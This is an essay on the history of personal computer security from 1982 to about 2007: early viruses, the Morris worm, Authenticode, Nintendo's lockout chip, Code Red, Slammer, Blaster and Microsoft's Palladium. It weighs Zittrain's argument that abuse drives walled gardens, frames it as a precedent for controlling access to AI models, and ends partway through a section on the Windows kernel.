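# How Viruses, Malware and Fraud Pushed Personal Computing Toward Walled Gardens, and What That Suggests for AI

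## The open personal computer and the argument that abuse would close it

A personal computer (PC) is a general-purpose machine that runs whatever programs its owner loads onto it. When hobbyists began using PCs in the 1970s, nobody had to approve a program before people could run it. That freedom also let people write viruses, spread worms and trick owners into installing software that stole from them. Over roughly four decades, computer and phone makers responded with technical controls, and many devices have become walled gardens, systems on which the maker decides which programs users may run. A gatekeeper is the company or authority whose approval a program, developer or user needs. Developers of AI models now make similar decisions about who may use a model and for what purpose, and the PC's history is the nearest precedent.

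### A machine open to outsiders

Offices in the 1970s and 1980s bought dedicated word processors and "smart" typewriters, whose makers fixed their functions at the factory. The Apple II, which Steve Jobs exhibited in 1977, showed a blinking cursor, and its owner could type in a program or load one that somebody else had written. *The Future of the Internet*, an essay by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain with a reply by Reed Hundt, says that Apple had no idea how people would use the machine.

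Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, traces the difference to the separation of hardware from software. PC makers published the documentation that outside programmers needed and often included a programming language with the machine. Zittrain calls technology that outsiders can extend without permission "generative". He judges it by how much effort it saves, how many tasks people can adapt it to, how easily they can master it and how freely they can get it. Paper does well on all four measures and an airplane on few. Whether the operating system's source code is open matters much less. Microsoft kept Windows proprietary, yet owners could install anyone's program without asking Microsoft.

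Online services of the 1980s, unlike the personal computer, were closed. A subscriber's PC exchanged data with CompuServe but did not ordinarily run programs that arrived over its network, and only the company's staff added features. Yupnet's *Chapter 3* (2008), an online chapter of Zittrain's book on the subject, describes such networks as both secure and sterile.

### Five ways to control what runs

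Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a program to show who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. To make the signature, the issuer runs the program through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, and then transforms that number with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can reverse the transformation with the matching public key.

In a toy example of code signing, a program consists of the numbers 12, 7 and 18, and its hash is the remainder when their sum is divided by 33. The sum is 37, so the hash is 4. The issuer's private key is 7, so the issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, gets 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, so the user's computer raises 16 to the third power, gets 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. It then hashes the program it received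 and accepts the file if that hash is also 4. If a virus has changed the 18 to 19, the hash is 5 and the check fails. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, because anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, and real hash functions make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash.

The computer still has to know that the public key belongs to the issuer. A certificate links a named party to a key, and a certificate authority signs the certificate with its own key, which the operating system already trusts. This does not prove that a program is harmless. Zittrain remarks that one could sign software as "Donald Duck". Control depends on who picks the trusted keys and how the machine treats all other software. It may show a warning or refuse to run the program.

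A sandbox lets a program reach only the files and functions it has been granted. This limits the damage a bad program can do without anyone having to judge the program beforehand. But useful programs often need to reach outside their sandboxes. Yupnet's *Chapter 7* (2008), from the same book, gives the example of an e-mail program, which needs to be able to open any document on the disk so that people can attach it.

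In app review, a store inspects a program before offering it to users. Microsoft ran a similar process early on for device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers, scanners and cameras. A developer could leave a driver unsigned, sign it independently or send it to Microsoft, which tested it and signed it if it passed. Review can catch problems that a signature check cannot, because a harmful program can have a valid signature. But someone has to decide what is unacceptable, and those rules can extend well beyond safety.

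The bootloader is the first software a device runs, and it loads the operating system. A locked bootloader loads only approved systems, usually by checking their signature against a key the maker built into the device. The approved operating system can then check every app, so control of the bootloader extends to apps. Unless owners can unlock the bootloader, they have to find a security flaw to exploit before they can replace the system.

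Remote attestation lets a device prove cryptographically to a distant service that it runs approved software. As the device starts, a protected chip records hashes of the software it loads. A bank's server, for instance, can send the device a random number, which the chip signs together with the recorded hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. The owner may still be free to install a different system, but the bank can refuse to deal with it. Attestation fits Zittrain's description of "trusted systems", a broader class that outsiders can trust "against the people who use them".

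### From open machines to locked ones

Zittrain's thesis combines such controls with a prediction about what buyers will want. His argument starts from the value of outside programs. Companies often fail to foresee what people need, and an open machine lets anyone with an idea try it. Skype's founders started the internet telephone service in 2003 with $250,000 and sold it two years later for at least $2.5 billion. They could reach millions of PCs without a deal with any telephone company or PC maker.

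Harmful programs travel the same way, and they are harder to stop than abuse of the telephone network was. In the early 1970s, people found that a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal produced the 2,600-hertz tone that AT&T's network used to signal an idle line, which let them make free calls. AT&T fixed the fault by separating the channel that carried conversations from the one that carried commands. The same fix would destroy the internet's usefulness, because delivering new programs to distant machines is part of what people want from it. Every open PC is therefore exposed to some degree, whichever company wrote its operating system.

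For years this exposure did little harm. Most virus writers worked for fun, and home users connected only briefly, over telephone lines. Zittrain argued that these protections were weakening as connections became permanent and criminals found ways to profit. In the autumn of 2003 a researcher put a PC online that appeared to relay other people's mail. Spammers found it within ten hours. Sixty-six hours after that, it had logged attempts to send 229,468 different messages to more than three million recipients.

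Consumers then become the deciding group. Publishers had long wanted copy protection and governments more control, but their pressure against open PCs led nowhere while buyers were content. Repeated trouble changes what buyers ask for, and Zittrain thinks they undervalue future inventions when they compare an open machine with a safer, limited one. He described two ways this change could happen. In the 2006 article, a "drumbeat" of security worries gradually shifts demand. In *Position Statement*, he imagined a single catastrophic virus outbreak, after which a commission would hastily adopt restrictive proposals.

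Sellers can easily meet the new demand. An operating-system maker can offer to help customers with any fault, provided they run only approved software. This gives it a say over every program on the machine. It might charge developers for approval, or approve software for free and still decide who succeeds. Automatic updates let the seller keep using that power after the sale. Shortly before the 2001 Super Bowl, for example, the satellite broadcaster DirecTV sent a signal that disabled the access cards of customers who had hacked their receivers.

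The last step in the thesis is about how companies and governments can use a control point once it exists. Apple once used an iTunes update to remove a feature that let people stream their music to others over the internet, apparently because of legal concerns. Zittrain foresaw a "license to code", which would begin by requiring only that every programmer have a verifiable identity. A government could later demand that operating-system makers revoke their approval of a program or its author, and an authoritarian government could use the same system for censorship. By 2008, his leading example of a locked device was the iPhone.

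### Middle ways

Zittrain thought people who valued the open PC would have to accept some controls or end up with worse ones. In 2006 he proposed a computer with a physical switch between two modes. The "green" mode would have its own operating system and data and run only vetted software, while the "red" mode would run anything. He also wrote of "safe" and "experimental" modes. The 2008 version used virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware, and gave the red one a reset button.

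He acknowledged several problems with his own design. Internet providers might charge more to connect a red machine, and employers might permit only green ones. People would want to move files from red to green, and those files could carry viruses. An infected red machine could still send spam to everybody else. Somebody would also have to decide which programs belonged on the green side, and users who could do that well would hardly need the switch.

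Some of Zittrain's other ideas address that problem of judgment more directly. Yupnet describes Herdict, a small program that was to pool anonymous reports from many PCs, so that a user deciding whether to run something could see how many other machines ran it, how long it had been around and whether experts' machines had it too. Users might also choose their own adviser, such as Microsoft or a public-interest group, and replace it, which they cannot do with the approver in a maker's own store. Zittrain also suggested that liability should rise with control, so that a company that screens what may run on its system would answer for more of the system's failures than one that leaves it open.

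### Objections and replies

The legal scholar David Post accepted much of this argument but doubted its conclusion. In *The Theory of Generativity*, a draft response to the 2006 article, he argued that locked devices might simply coexist with open ones, since adding 500 million locked TiVo video recorders to 400 million open PCs takes nothing away from the PCs. Zittrain's article partly answers this by noting that people who buy the recorder instead of a PC are no longer potential users of new programs, and that an invention like the online auction works only if a great many people can join. So it matters whether locked devices add to open ones or replace them, which is an empirical question.

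In the published version of *The Theory of Generativity*, Post (2010) questioned Zittrain's claim that generative systems cannot sustain themselves under attack. Post did not see how anyone could know that, and thought such systems might have defences that nobody yet understood. But Post found parts of Zittrain's account more persuasive over time.

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favours free markets, rejected more of this argument. Thierer (2010) argues in *The Case for Internet Optimism, Part 2* that openness was in no danger and that walled gardens tend to fail. America Online had 25 million subscribers paying about $20 a month and merged with Time Warner, but within a decade it was a minor company. Hackers also removed makers' restrictions quickly. In a count of eight phones, players and tablets, from the original iPhone to the iPad and iPhone 4, all had been cracked within 38 days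 and two within a day. Thierer thinks people who choose a simple device that works are not making a mistake. The economist Bruce Owen, whom Thierer quotes, adds that suppliers have reason to keep offering flexibility as long as users value it, and that cautious users protect others by leaving fewer machines to infect.

The jailbreaking figures are weaker evidence than they look. A writer whom Thierer cites calls the people who get around such locks a notable part of the market, but Thierer grants that not every user will make the effort or take the risk, since a failed attempt can ruin the device. A lock that experts break in a day may therefore still limit what many other people run. The figures also stop in 2010, and makers could improve their locks. Thierer also concedes that the strongest argument on the other side is that locked systems are easier for governments and companies to control,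 though he would prefer to address this by limiting governments' powers. Post presses this point against him, arguing that Apple's store might hold 100,000 apps and still be unlikely to offer Chinese users a tool for getting past state censorship. Owen disputed Zittrain's prediction that frightened users would overreact, and thought they might just as easily strike a balance or even react too weakly. According to Boston Review's *Jonathan Zittrain* page, Zittrain's final response to the forum in which Owen took part was that the best solutions do not assume that every gain in security must reduce generativity.

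Another objection is that companies often lock systems for reasons other than security, such as earning money, protecting copyrighted material or keeping products reliable. Zittrain's own examples support this. Microsoft required makers of add-ons for its Xbox games console to obtain a licence and share their profits, perhaps because it sold the console at a loss. TiVo restricted the copying of recordings at a time when the broadcaster NBC owned a stake in the company and a competitor that allowed more sharing had been sued. Jobs defended the closed iPhone as more reliable, saying "You don't want your phone to be like a PC." He said customers would not want to load three apps and then find that the phone no longer made calls.

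Zittrain can reply that such motives are old and had repeatedly failed to close the PC. A 2002 bill in the US Congress that would have compelled makers of devices and software to enforce copying restrictions did not pass. On his account, those efforts lacked the buyers' consent, which abuse leads them to give. Zittrain (2015) still held in *The Future of the Internet* that security concerns had largely prompted the enclosure. But convenience alone, without any threat from viruses, led people to accept the closed TiVo. They bought it because it recorded television dependably, and most owners did not know there was a computer inside.

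### Telling the motives apart

Fear, profit and convenience can all lead to the same restrictions, so we can tell which was responsible only from the details of each case. Four questions help us find those details.

- **Which attack was cited?** A restriction that answers a specific and documented abuse supports Zittrain's thesis. One that came before any abuse, or that reaches far beyond it, points elsewhere.
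- **Who held the keys afterwards?** The power to approve may rest with the owner, an employer, several competing authorities or the maker alone.
- **Which opt-out route remained?** This means any way left to the owner to run unapproved software, from a setting in a menu to nothing short of breaking the lock.
- **Which other motive was present?** Fees, copy protection, reliability and government pressure are the usual candidates.

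In the mid-2000s, Microsoft controlled Xbox software much more tightly than Windows drivers. Zittrain reports no attack as the reason for the Xbox lock. Microsoft alone granted licences, offered no general way around them, and collected royalties. Microsoft also tested and signed Windows drivers, but an author could skip both steps and lose only the customers whose settings blocked unsigned software.

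## 1982 to 2001: computer viruses, antivirus software and the first signed programs

### Viruses on floppy disks

Rich Skrenta was a ninth-grader near Pittsburgh when he wrote Elk Cloner, the first virus to spread among personal computers. According to *1st PC virus a practical joke* (Jesdanun, 2007), Skrenta had altered the games he swapped with friends so that they displayed taunts, until many friends refused his disks. Over a winter break, he found a way to make his Apple II alter the disks by itself. When someone started the computer from an infected disk, the virus copied itself into memory. If the user then inserted a clean disk and typed "catalog" to list its files, the virus copied itself onto that disk too. It displayed a poem on every fiftieth start. Skrenta began passing it around his school and a computer club in early 1982.

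Brain, one of the first viruses for IBM-compatible PCs, spread in much the same way. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) dates its first sighting to October 1987. At first most PCs had no hard disk, so people started them from floppies, and an infected PC copied Brain onto other floppies used in it. Brain could not infect hard disks, so it nearly died out once people started their PCs from those instead.

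White and colleagues at IBM tracked infections among several hundred thousand PCs for six years. They modelled a virus as a disease, in which each infected computer has some chance every day of infecting another and some chance that its user will notice and remove the virus. A virus can spread widely only if infections outpace removals. Even then it spreads slowly when people mostly swap disks with the same few colleagues, and it levels off after months or years. Well-prepared organisations had about one incident per quarter for every thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the operating system of most PCs, but fewer than a tenth had ever turned up in a real incident. The sample resembled large American companies with central teams for handling infections, so homes and schools may have fared worse.

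### The Morris worm

A worm spreads across a network by itself, without disks. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on 2 November 1988. It guessed passwords and exploited a known flaw in Unix, the operating system on many of the university and research computers that then made up most of the internet. By the next morning it had slowed many of them almost to a halt. Estimates of the number affected range from 1,000 to 6,000, out of about 60,000 machines online. Morris said he had only wanted to count the connected computers, and analysis of the program supported him, according to Zittrain's essay in Boston Review. A programming error had made the worm far more disruptive than he intended.

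The response was mild. Computer scientists at Berkeley coordinated repairs, and the US Defense Department funded the CERT Coordination Center to collect and circulate warnings. Engineers who worked on internet standards published a paper calling for better computer ethics. A court gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Zittrain observes that nobody seriously proposed redesigning the network, because the threat seemed far too small to justify it.

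Few comparable disruptions followed in the next decade. Besides the short telephone connections and the lack of profit in viruses, Zittrain credits the professional administrators who ran most connected machines and learned to install fixes promptly. He also credits the restraint of virus writers. Morris could easily have made his worm delete files but did not, and most later virus writers also wrote viruses that did little except spread.

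### Protection as an extra purchase

PC owners who worried about viruses could buy a program to find them. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Macs had malware long before Mac OS X* (2024), John Norstad of Northwestern University released Disinfectant for the Macintosh in 1989, two months before Symantec launched a commercial rival. So many people asked IBM for help that it began selling its in-house scanner that October for $35, according to Kaspersky. There were still few viruses to detect. The author of Flu_Shot, another early program, recalls in CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* that its first release covered all 81 viruses then known.

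Most antivirus programs searched a computer for stretches of code from known viruses. They blocked programs that matched and let everything else run, whereas a walled garden blocks everything except approved programs. Antivirus makers gained some power because they decided what to list as harmful, but an owner could pick a different maker, switch the scanner off or never buy one.

In 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe out hundreds of thousands of PCs, and later reports said millions. The virus would overwrite part of the hard disk of any infected PC started on 6 March. People queued around the block for antivirus software, and some shops sold out. White and colleagues had estimated that about as many disks would fail that day from ordinary hardware faults as from the virus, and the disaster never came. Zittrain would later predict this kind of public overreaction,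 but in 1992 people wanted an accessory for the open PC, and they went on using the PC as before.

Antivirus software did less than its buyers may have hoped. White and colleagues found that good antivirus software and central management made outbreaks smaller within an organisation. But the software did not explain which viruses became more or less common worldwide, since even older scanners detected all the common ones. Changes in the computers themselves mattered more. Many viruses that infected program files stopped Windows 3.1 from starting, so users had to remove them, while viruses in the startup area of a disk went unnoticed and came to cause nearly 90% of incidents. The finding is more credible because it came from IBM, which sold antivirus software.

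### Viruses inside documents

Disk viruses lost their lead after 1995, when Concept appeared. It was a macro virus, written in the small programming language that Microsoft had built into Word so that users could automate their work. A Word document could contain such a program, and people exchanged documents far more freely than software, by disk, over office networks and as e-mail attachments. A student project at Stanford (2000) notes that Concept attacked Word, not Windows or the Macintosh system. Concept stayed at the top of the virus rankings for four years, according to Zenkin (2000).

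Melissa, a macro virus that appeared in March 1999, spread by e-mail. When someone opened an infected document, the virus sent copies to the first 50 entries in that person's address book. CERT (1999) received its first confirmed reports on a Friday, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers. One site received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes. Melissa spread because people opened the attachment and allowed its macros to run, not because it exploited a new flaw. Word 97 had an option that warned about macros and offered to block them.

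Slow spread therefore cannot explain why the PC stayed open at the end of the 1990s. A survey reported by Newsbytes (2000) found that incidents per thousand company machines had roughly doubled every year for five years. But Melissa was fairly harmless and easy to detect, and its author had no obvious way to profit. The antivirus industry also adapted. One contributor to Virus Bulletin wrote that Melissa turned antivirus from a product into a service, with immediate updates and support at all hours. Customers now depended on an antivirus company's continuing judgement, though they could still choose which company to use.

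### Java and ActiveX

By 1996, meanwhile, a web page could include a program that started as the page opened, without the user deliberately downloading and running it. Users expected to be able to read strangers' pages safely, as Hopwood (1997) points out in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*. Browser makers had to decide what these programs could do, and two companies chose differently.

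Sun Microsystems' Java put each downloaded program, called an applet, in a sandbox. No applet, whoever had written it, could read the user's files or take over the machine. Microsoft's ActiveX had no sandbox for its ordinary programs, called controls. A control either did not run or could do anything the user could do. To help people decide which controls to run, Microsoft introduced Authenticode, a system for signing programs, in the summer of 1996.

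Both designs had weaknesses. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found a significant number of flaws in the two browsers that then supported Java, some caused by simple programming errors and others by unexpected interactions between features. A hostile applet could escape through such a flaw, but somebody first had to find it, and the maker could then fix it in the next version. A hostile ActiveX control needed only a user's consent. In January 1997 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, demonstrated such a control on television. As Bugtraq (1997) described it, the control looked for the finance program Quicken and added a transfer to its list of pending payments. The victim would approve the theft the next time he or she sent the batch to the bank with a valid code.

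Microsoft argued, reasonably, that when a program needed more than a sandbox allowed, users had to know whom to hold responsible for it. Sun and Netscape, the maker of the rival Navigator browser, soon added signing to Java. In Netscape's version, a signed applet could ask for a particular power beyond the sandbox, and the user could grant or refuse it.

### An Authenticode check, step by step

Suppose a user of Internet Explorer 3.0, Microsoft's browser, opened a page that needed Progressive Networks' signed RealAudio control, which played sound. The control's file contained the program, the company's signature and its certificate.

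1. The browser downloaded the file and looked for a signature. At the default setting, it rejected a file that had none.
2. It checked that a certificate authority, usually the company VeriSign, had signed the certificate.
3. It checked the signature against a fresh hash of the program, which would reveal any change since Progressive Networks signed it.
4. If everything matched, it displayed the publisher's name and asked whether to go ahead.
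5. If the user agreed, the control ran without restrictions. The browser did not check signatures on controls already stored on the disk.

None of these steps examines what the program does, and Microsoft acknowledged that Authenticode did not check for bugs or malicious intent. The company expected publishers to behave better if people could trace them.

Hopwood found that a signature could mislead people even when the publisher was honest. IntraApp, a signed control for company networks, let users start programs by clicking icons on a web page. The page named the file that listed the programs, and any page on the internet could name its own file. An attacker could therefore show a harmless-looking icon that ran any program the attacker supplied. The control worked as its author had designed it, and a demonstration version was in Microsoft's public gallery for several months.

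The control that Microsoft and VeriSign gained was limited. Unless an employer had fixed the setting, users could choose "medium", which asked about unsigned controls, or "low", which accepted everything. Programs installed from a disk needed no signature. A certificate cost an individual $20 and a company $400. Microsoft accredited several authorities, but Edelman (2005), in *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads*, says that VeriSign issued almost all the certificates, so its power to revoke them mattered most. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft and VeriSign Provide First Technology For Secure Downloading of Software Over the Internet* (1996), mentioned malicious code in general but no particular attack. Competition also played a part, as Microsoft used the feature to argue that its browser was safer than Netscape's.

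### Exploder and the false Microsoft certificates

Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, set out to show how little a software signature guaranteed. In June 1996 he posted an ActiveX control called Exploder, which waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and turned off the computer if the hardware allowed it. By 23 August he had bought an individual certificate from VeriSign and signed the control with it. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) responded that users now had proof of the publisher's identity and could pursue him if they objected to what his program did.

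According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, Microsoft and VeriSign accused McLain of breaking the publishers' pledge not to sign harmful software. After several weeks VeriSign revoked the certificate, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission. This had little effect at first, because Internet Explorer could not check for revoked certificates until version 3.0.1.

Supporters of ActiveX said the system had worked, since VeriSign had identified the publisher and withdrawn the certificate. But McLain had announced what Exploder did, and someone with worse intentions could have written a control that quietly copied files or, as O'Reilly notes, erased the evidence of where it came from. Li Gong, who worked on Java's security at Sun, doubted the law would help much either. Software companies rarely accepted legal liability for their products, so "accountability is a potential,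 not a reality", Gong wrote in RISKS Forum.

Proof of identity also failed in 2001, when VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation", on 29 and 30 January, to a person who falsely claimed to work there. Microsoft's 1996 announcement had promised that VeriSign's checks would rule out impostors. Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001) explains that the browser would still have asked before running a program signed with these certificates, even for users who had chosen to trust Microsoft, because Windows stored trust by certificate, not by name. But the prompt would have shown Microsoft's name, and to spot the fraud a user would have had to open the certificate and recognise the issue date.

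VeriSign revoked both certificates, but browsers could not detect this because VeriSign had left the address of its list of revoked certificates out of its code-signing certificates. Microsoft therefore wrote an update for every version of Windows since 1995 that put such a list on the user's computer. Only Microsoft, as the maker of the operating system, could correct VeriSign's mistake on users' machines. Even with the update, a user could override the warning and run the program.

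### Nintendo's lockout chip

Nintendo had built a much stricter system a decade before Authenticode, though not in response to malware. Its Nintendo Entertainment System, a games console that reached the United States in 1985, contained a chip that acted as a lock, and each authorised game cartridge contained a matching chip that acted as a key. The console would not run a game unless the cartridge's chip sent it a coded message (Rader, 1992, in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*).

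The lock gave Nintendo power over the companies that made games. Nintendo manufactured its licensees' cartridges and sold them to the licensees. It allowed each licensee five new games a year and barred them from offering those games for other home consoles for two years. Nintendo said it needed to control the quality and quantity of games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*. At the time, it held about 80% of a $5-billion market, and its competitors said it was restricting supply illegally. A cap might lead publishers to release only their best games, but keeping games off rival consoles does not improve their quality.

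Makers of earlier consoles lacked this power. The original Atari company tried and failed to stop the publisher Activision from selling games for its machine, according to The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*. Buyers accepted Nintendo's closed machine in place of one that outsiders could write for, without being prompted by a security scare. This is evidence that a walled garden can develop without fear. It is weaker evidence about the PC, because people bought consoles to play games and had no years of work and software on them that a lock would cut off.

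Atari Games, one of the companies formed when the original Atari was broken up, tried to make its own key. Its engineers peeled the chips apart layer by layer but could not work out the code. In 1988 its lawyer got a copy of Nintendo's program from the US Copyright Office by falsely saying that the company was defending a lawsuit over it. Atari Games then built a chip that produced the same signals and sold unlicensed cartridges. In 1992 the appeals court upheld an order against the company, finding that it had probably infringed Nintendo's copyright. The court held that copyright protected Nintendo's particular program but not the general idea of sending a signal to unlock a console.

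## 2001 to 2007: internet worms and restrictions on what runs inside Windows

### Worms that needed no help

Melissa could spread only when people opened an attachment. The worms Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, which struck Windows machines between 2001 and 2003, needed no action from the user, only a connected computer that lacked a security fix. All three exploited buffer overruns. A buffer overrun occurs when a program puts incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the program's record of which instruction to run next. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run instructions contained in the data.

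Code Red, which appeared on 12 July 2001, attacked Microsoft's web-server software by trying random internet addresses. In its first version, the random-number generator started from the same value on every machine, so every copy tried the same list of addresses and mostly reached computers that were already infected or not vulnerable. A version without this mistake appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak, according to the internet measurement group CAIDA. Code Red mostly defaced web pages, but CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw from 4 August, left a backdoor through which an outsider could run any program.

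Slammer, also known as Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Code Red had to contact a machine and wait for a reply before sending itself. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second.

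A rough calculation gives nearly the same speed. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one packet in 57,000 reached one. At 4,000 packets a second, each infected machine infected another about every 14 seconds. Because the newly infected machines also spread the worm, the total doubled about every ten seconds.

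The Slammer worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It contained no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond quickly enough to such worms and that defences would have to be automatic.

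Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer used about six months before that worm appeared. It released the fix for Blaster's flaw on 16 July 2003, less than four weeks before Blaster appeared on 11 August. Blaster attacked Windows 2000 and XP, which ran on ordinary desktop computers, and tried to flood Microsoft's update site with traffic. Monitors that watched unused internet addresses detected about 106,000 infected machines in a day, while Government Executive's *Blindsided* (2004) gives a total of 8 million by April 2004. The longer period explains some of this 75-fold difference, but probably not all of it. A year after the outbreak, the monitors still detected Blaster at more than 200,000 addresses over two months. Many owners evidently did not know that their machines were infected, or did not care.

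### Malware becomes a business

SoBig, a worm that spread by e-mail, accounted for 70% of all e-mail in late August 2003, according to Government Executive. By then, criminals could make money by controlling other people's PCs. They assembled infected machines into botnets, networks of computers that can be controlled remotely. According to Zittrain's essay in Boston Review, they used botnets to send spam, or to flood a gambling site with traffic until its owner paid them to stop. The going rate for such an attack was reputedly about $50,000 a day. One botnet took up 15% of Yahoo's search capacity while searching for text that would help spam get past filters.

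Dave Dagon, a researcher who had founded a company to fight botnets, estimated that close to 30 million computers were infected. The figure is only a rough guide, since his company stood to gain from alarm. But even far fewer infected computers would have given malware writers an obvious way to profit, which the author of Melissa had lacked. The prospect of profit also gave them a reason to keep their programs hidden.

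### Microsoft changes the defaults

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" as attacks that led to the memo. Gates wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He also had a commercial reason, because Microsoft wanted customers to adopt its new .NET software for online services, and he warned that people would be unwilling or unable to use it if they did not trust it.

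Windows XP shipped in 2001 with a firewall, which blocks connections the PC did not initiate, but Microsoft had left it off by default. Three days after Blaster appeared, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reported that new copies would have the firewall fully on. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company's security, said that Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of an existing product.

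Existing users got the same change in Service Pack 2, a free update that Microsoft (2004) released to PC makers on 6 August 2004. Microsoft expected automatic updates to deliver it to about 100 million PCs within two months. The update also used a new feature of Intel and AMD processors to mark parts of memory as holding data only. If a buffer overrun placed instructions there, the processor would not run them. Microsoft switched off little-used services that accepted connections from the network.

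These measures restricted network connections more than they restricted what owners could do with their computers. *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the update (Andersen and Abella, 2004) includes the one-line command that administrators could use to reopen a blocked connection. Developers did not need Microsoft's approval to write programs, though some had to change their software. Several antivirus and firewall products lost functions, according to Virus Bulletin (2004).

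A firewall also does nothing about software that people choose to install. Zittrain's example was the file-sharing program KaZaA, which was advertised as free of spyware but altered the user's browser and installed extra software that stayed after KaZaA was removed. In a December 2005 study that Zittrain cites, 81% of home computers still lacked basic protections such as current antivirus software or an effective firewall.

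### Palladium

Microsoft was also working on a more ambitious plan, code-named Palladium, which it presented in July 2002 (Microsoft, 2002). Palladium would add a security chip and other new hardware to the PC and create a protected area alongside ordinary Windows. LaMacchia, a software architect at the company, wrote in a set of slides that the aim was to "protect software from software", including from malicious programs that had already reached the innermost level of the system.

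The design had four parts. "Curtained" memory would keep each program's data hidden from other programs and even from the operating system, as EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) explains. Secure input and output would protect data passing between a program and the keyboard or screen. Sealed storage would encrypt data so that only approved software on the same machine could unlock it. Remote attestation would prove to distant services what software the machine was running.

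Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, described how these parts might work together when someone bought a film. As the PC started, the chip would record a hash of its hardware and software. A small security program inside Windows would check that the hardware was on an approved list and that the software had valid, unrevoked signatures. The chip would then certify to Disney's server that the PC was running an authorised player, and the server would send an encrypted copy of *Snow White*. The chip would release the key only to that player, and only while the system remained in its approved state, so the film would stay locked if the owner modified the player to make copies.

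*'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) focuses on who benefits from the security. Anderson argued that trusted computing was originally meant for copy protection. Intel wanted the PC to be the centre of home entertainment and feared that film and music companies would choose other devices if it could not protect their work. Anderson nicknamed the trusted computing chip "Fritz" after Senator Fritz Hollings, who had sponsored a failed bill to make such controls compulsory.

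But Anderson thought lock-in would be worth more to Microsoft than stopping piracy. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 only had to install another program, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need a signed certificate from each client before it could convert those files. According to a standard economic argument, a software company is worth about as much as the total cost of switching all its customers to rivals. A dominant seller in a mature market can therefore grow faster than the market only by making it harder for customers to leave.

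Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he warned that a company or government could order every PC to refuse to open a particular document, and that PCs might one day reject free operating systems altogether. He also disputed that Palladium would stop viruses, because Microsoft had promised that existing programs would still run, and so existing viruses would too. He was right about infection, but a virus in ordinary Windows could not have read a banking key in curtained memory.

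Supporters replied that the chip was a neutral tool, like encryption, and should not be condemned just because copy protection was one of its uses. Owners would also have a choice, since Microsoft planned to ship Palladium switched off, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003). Anderson agreed that people could turn it off but warned that without the chip's keys they might be unable to open their own files or reach their bank accounts, and that by 2008 these consequences might be intolerable. So the dispute was more about whether banks, publishers and employers would come to require the chip than about the chip itself.

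### What Microsoft dropped and what it kept

Anderson's prediction went untested because software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for the protected area. In May 2004, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* reported that Microsoft had dropped Palladium, by then renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), for that reason. A Microsoft manager insisted the project was "alive and kicking", according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004). But a year later, Engadget's *Microsoft scaling back Palladium in Longhorn* (2005) reported that little besides a feature called Secure Startup would appear in the next Windows, which Microsoft sold as Vista.

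Secure Startup became BitLocker, which protects the owner against a thief by encrypting the disk, and can have the chip withhold the key if someone has tampered with the startup software. Stallman accepted in 2015 that the chips then in PCs were "not dangerous", because companies had failed to use them for copy protection. He withdrew this in 2022 because newer chips supported remote attestation. In January 2026 the GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* objected that Windows sends BitLocker's keys to Microsoft, which can then be forced to give them to the FBI. This is overstated, because Windows also lets owners save a recovery key to a file or print it, though many accept the default.

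Palladium's failure is evidence against the simplest version of Zittrain's thesis. Worms were at their worst between 2001 and 2004, but they did not create enough demand for a closed PC to make software companies rewrite their products, and buyers got a firewall instead.

### Closing the kernel

Microsoft had more success restricting the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls memory, files and hardware. The kernel runs at the processor's most privileged level, while ordinary programs run at a lower level and have to go through the kernel to use these resources. When a program requests a list of files, for example, Windows looks up the address of the right kernel routine in a table and runs that routine.

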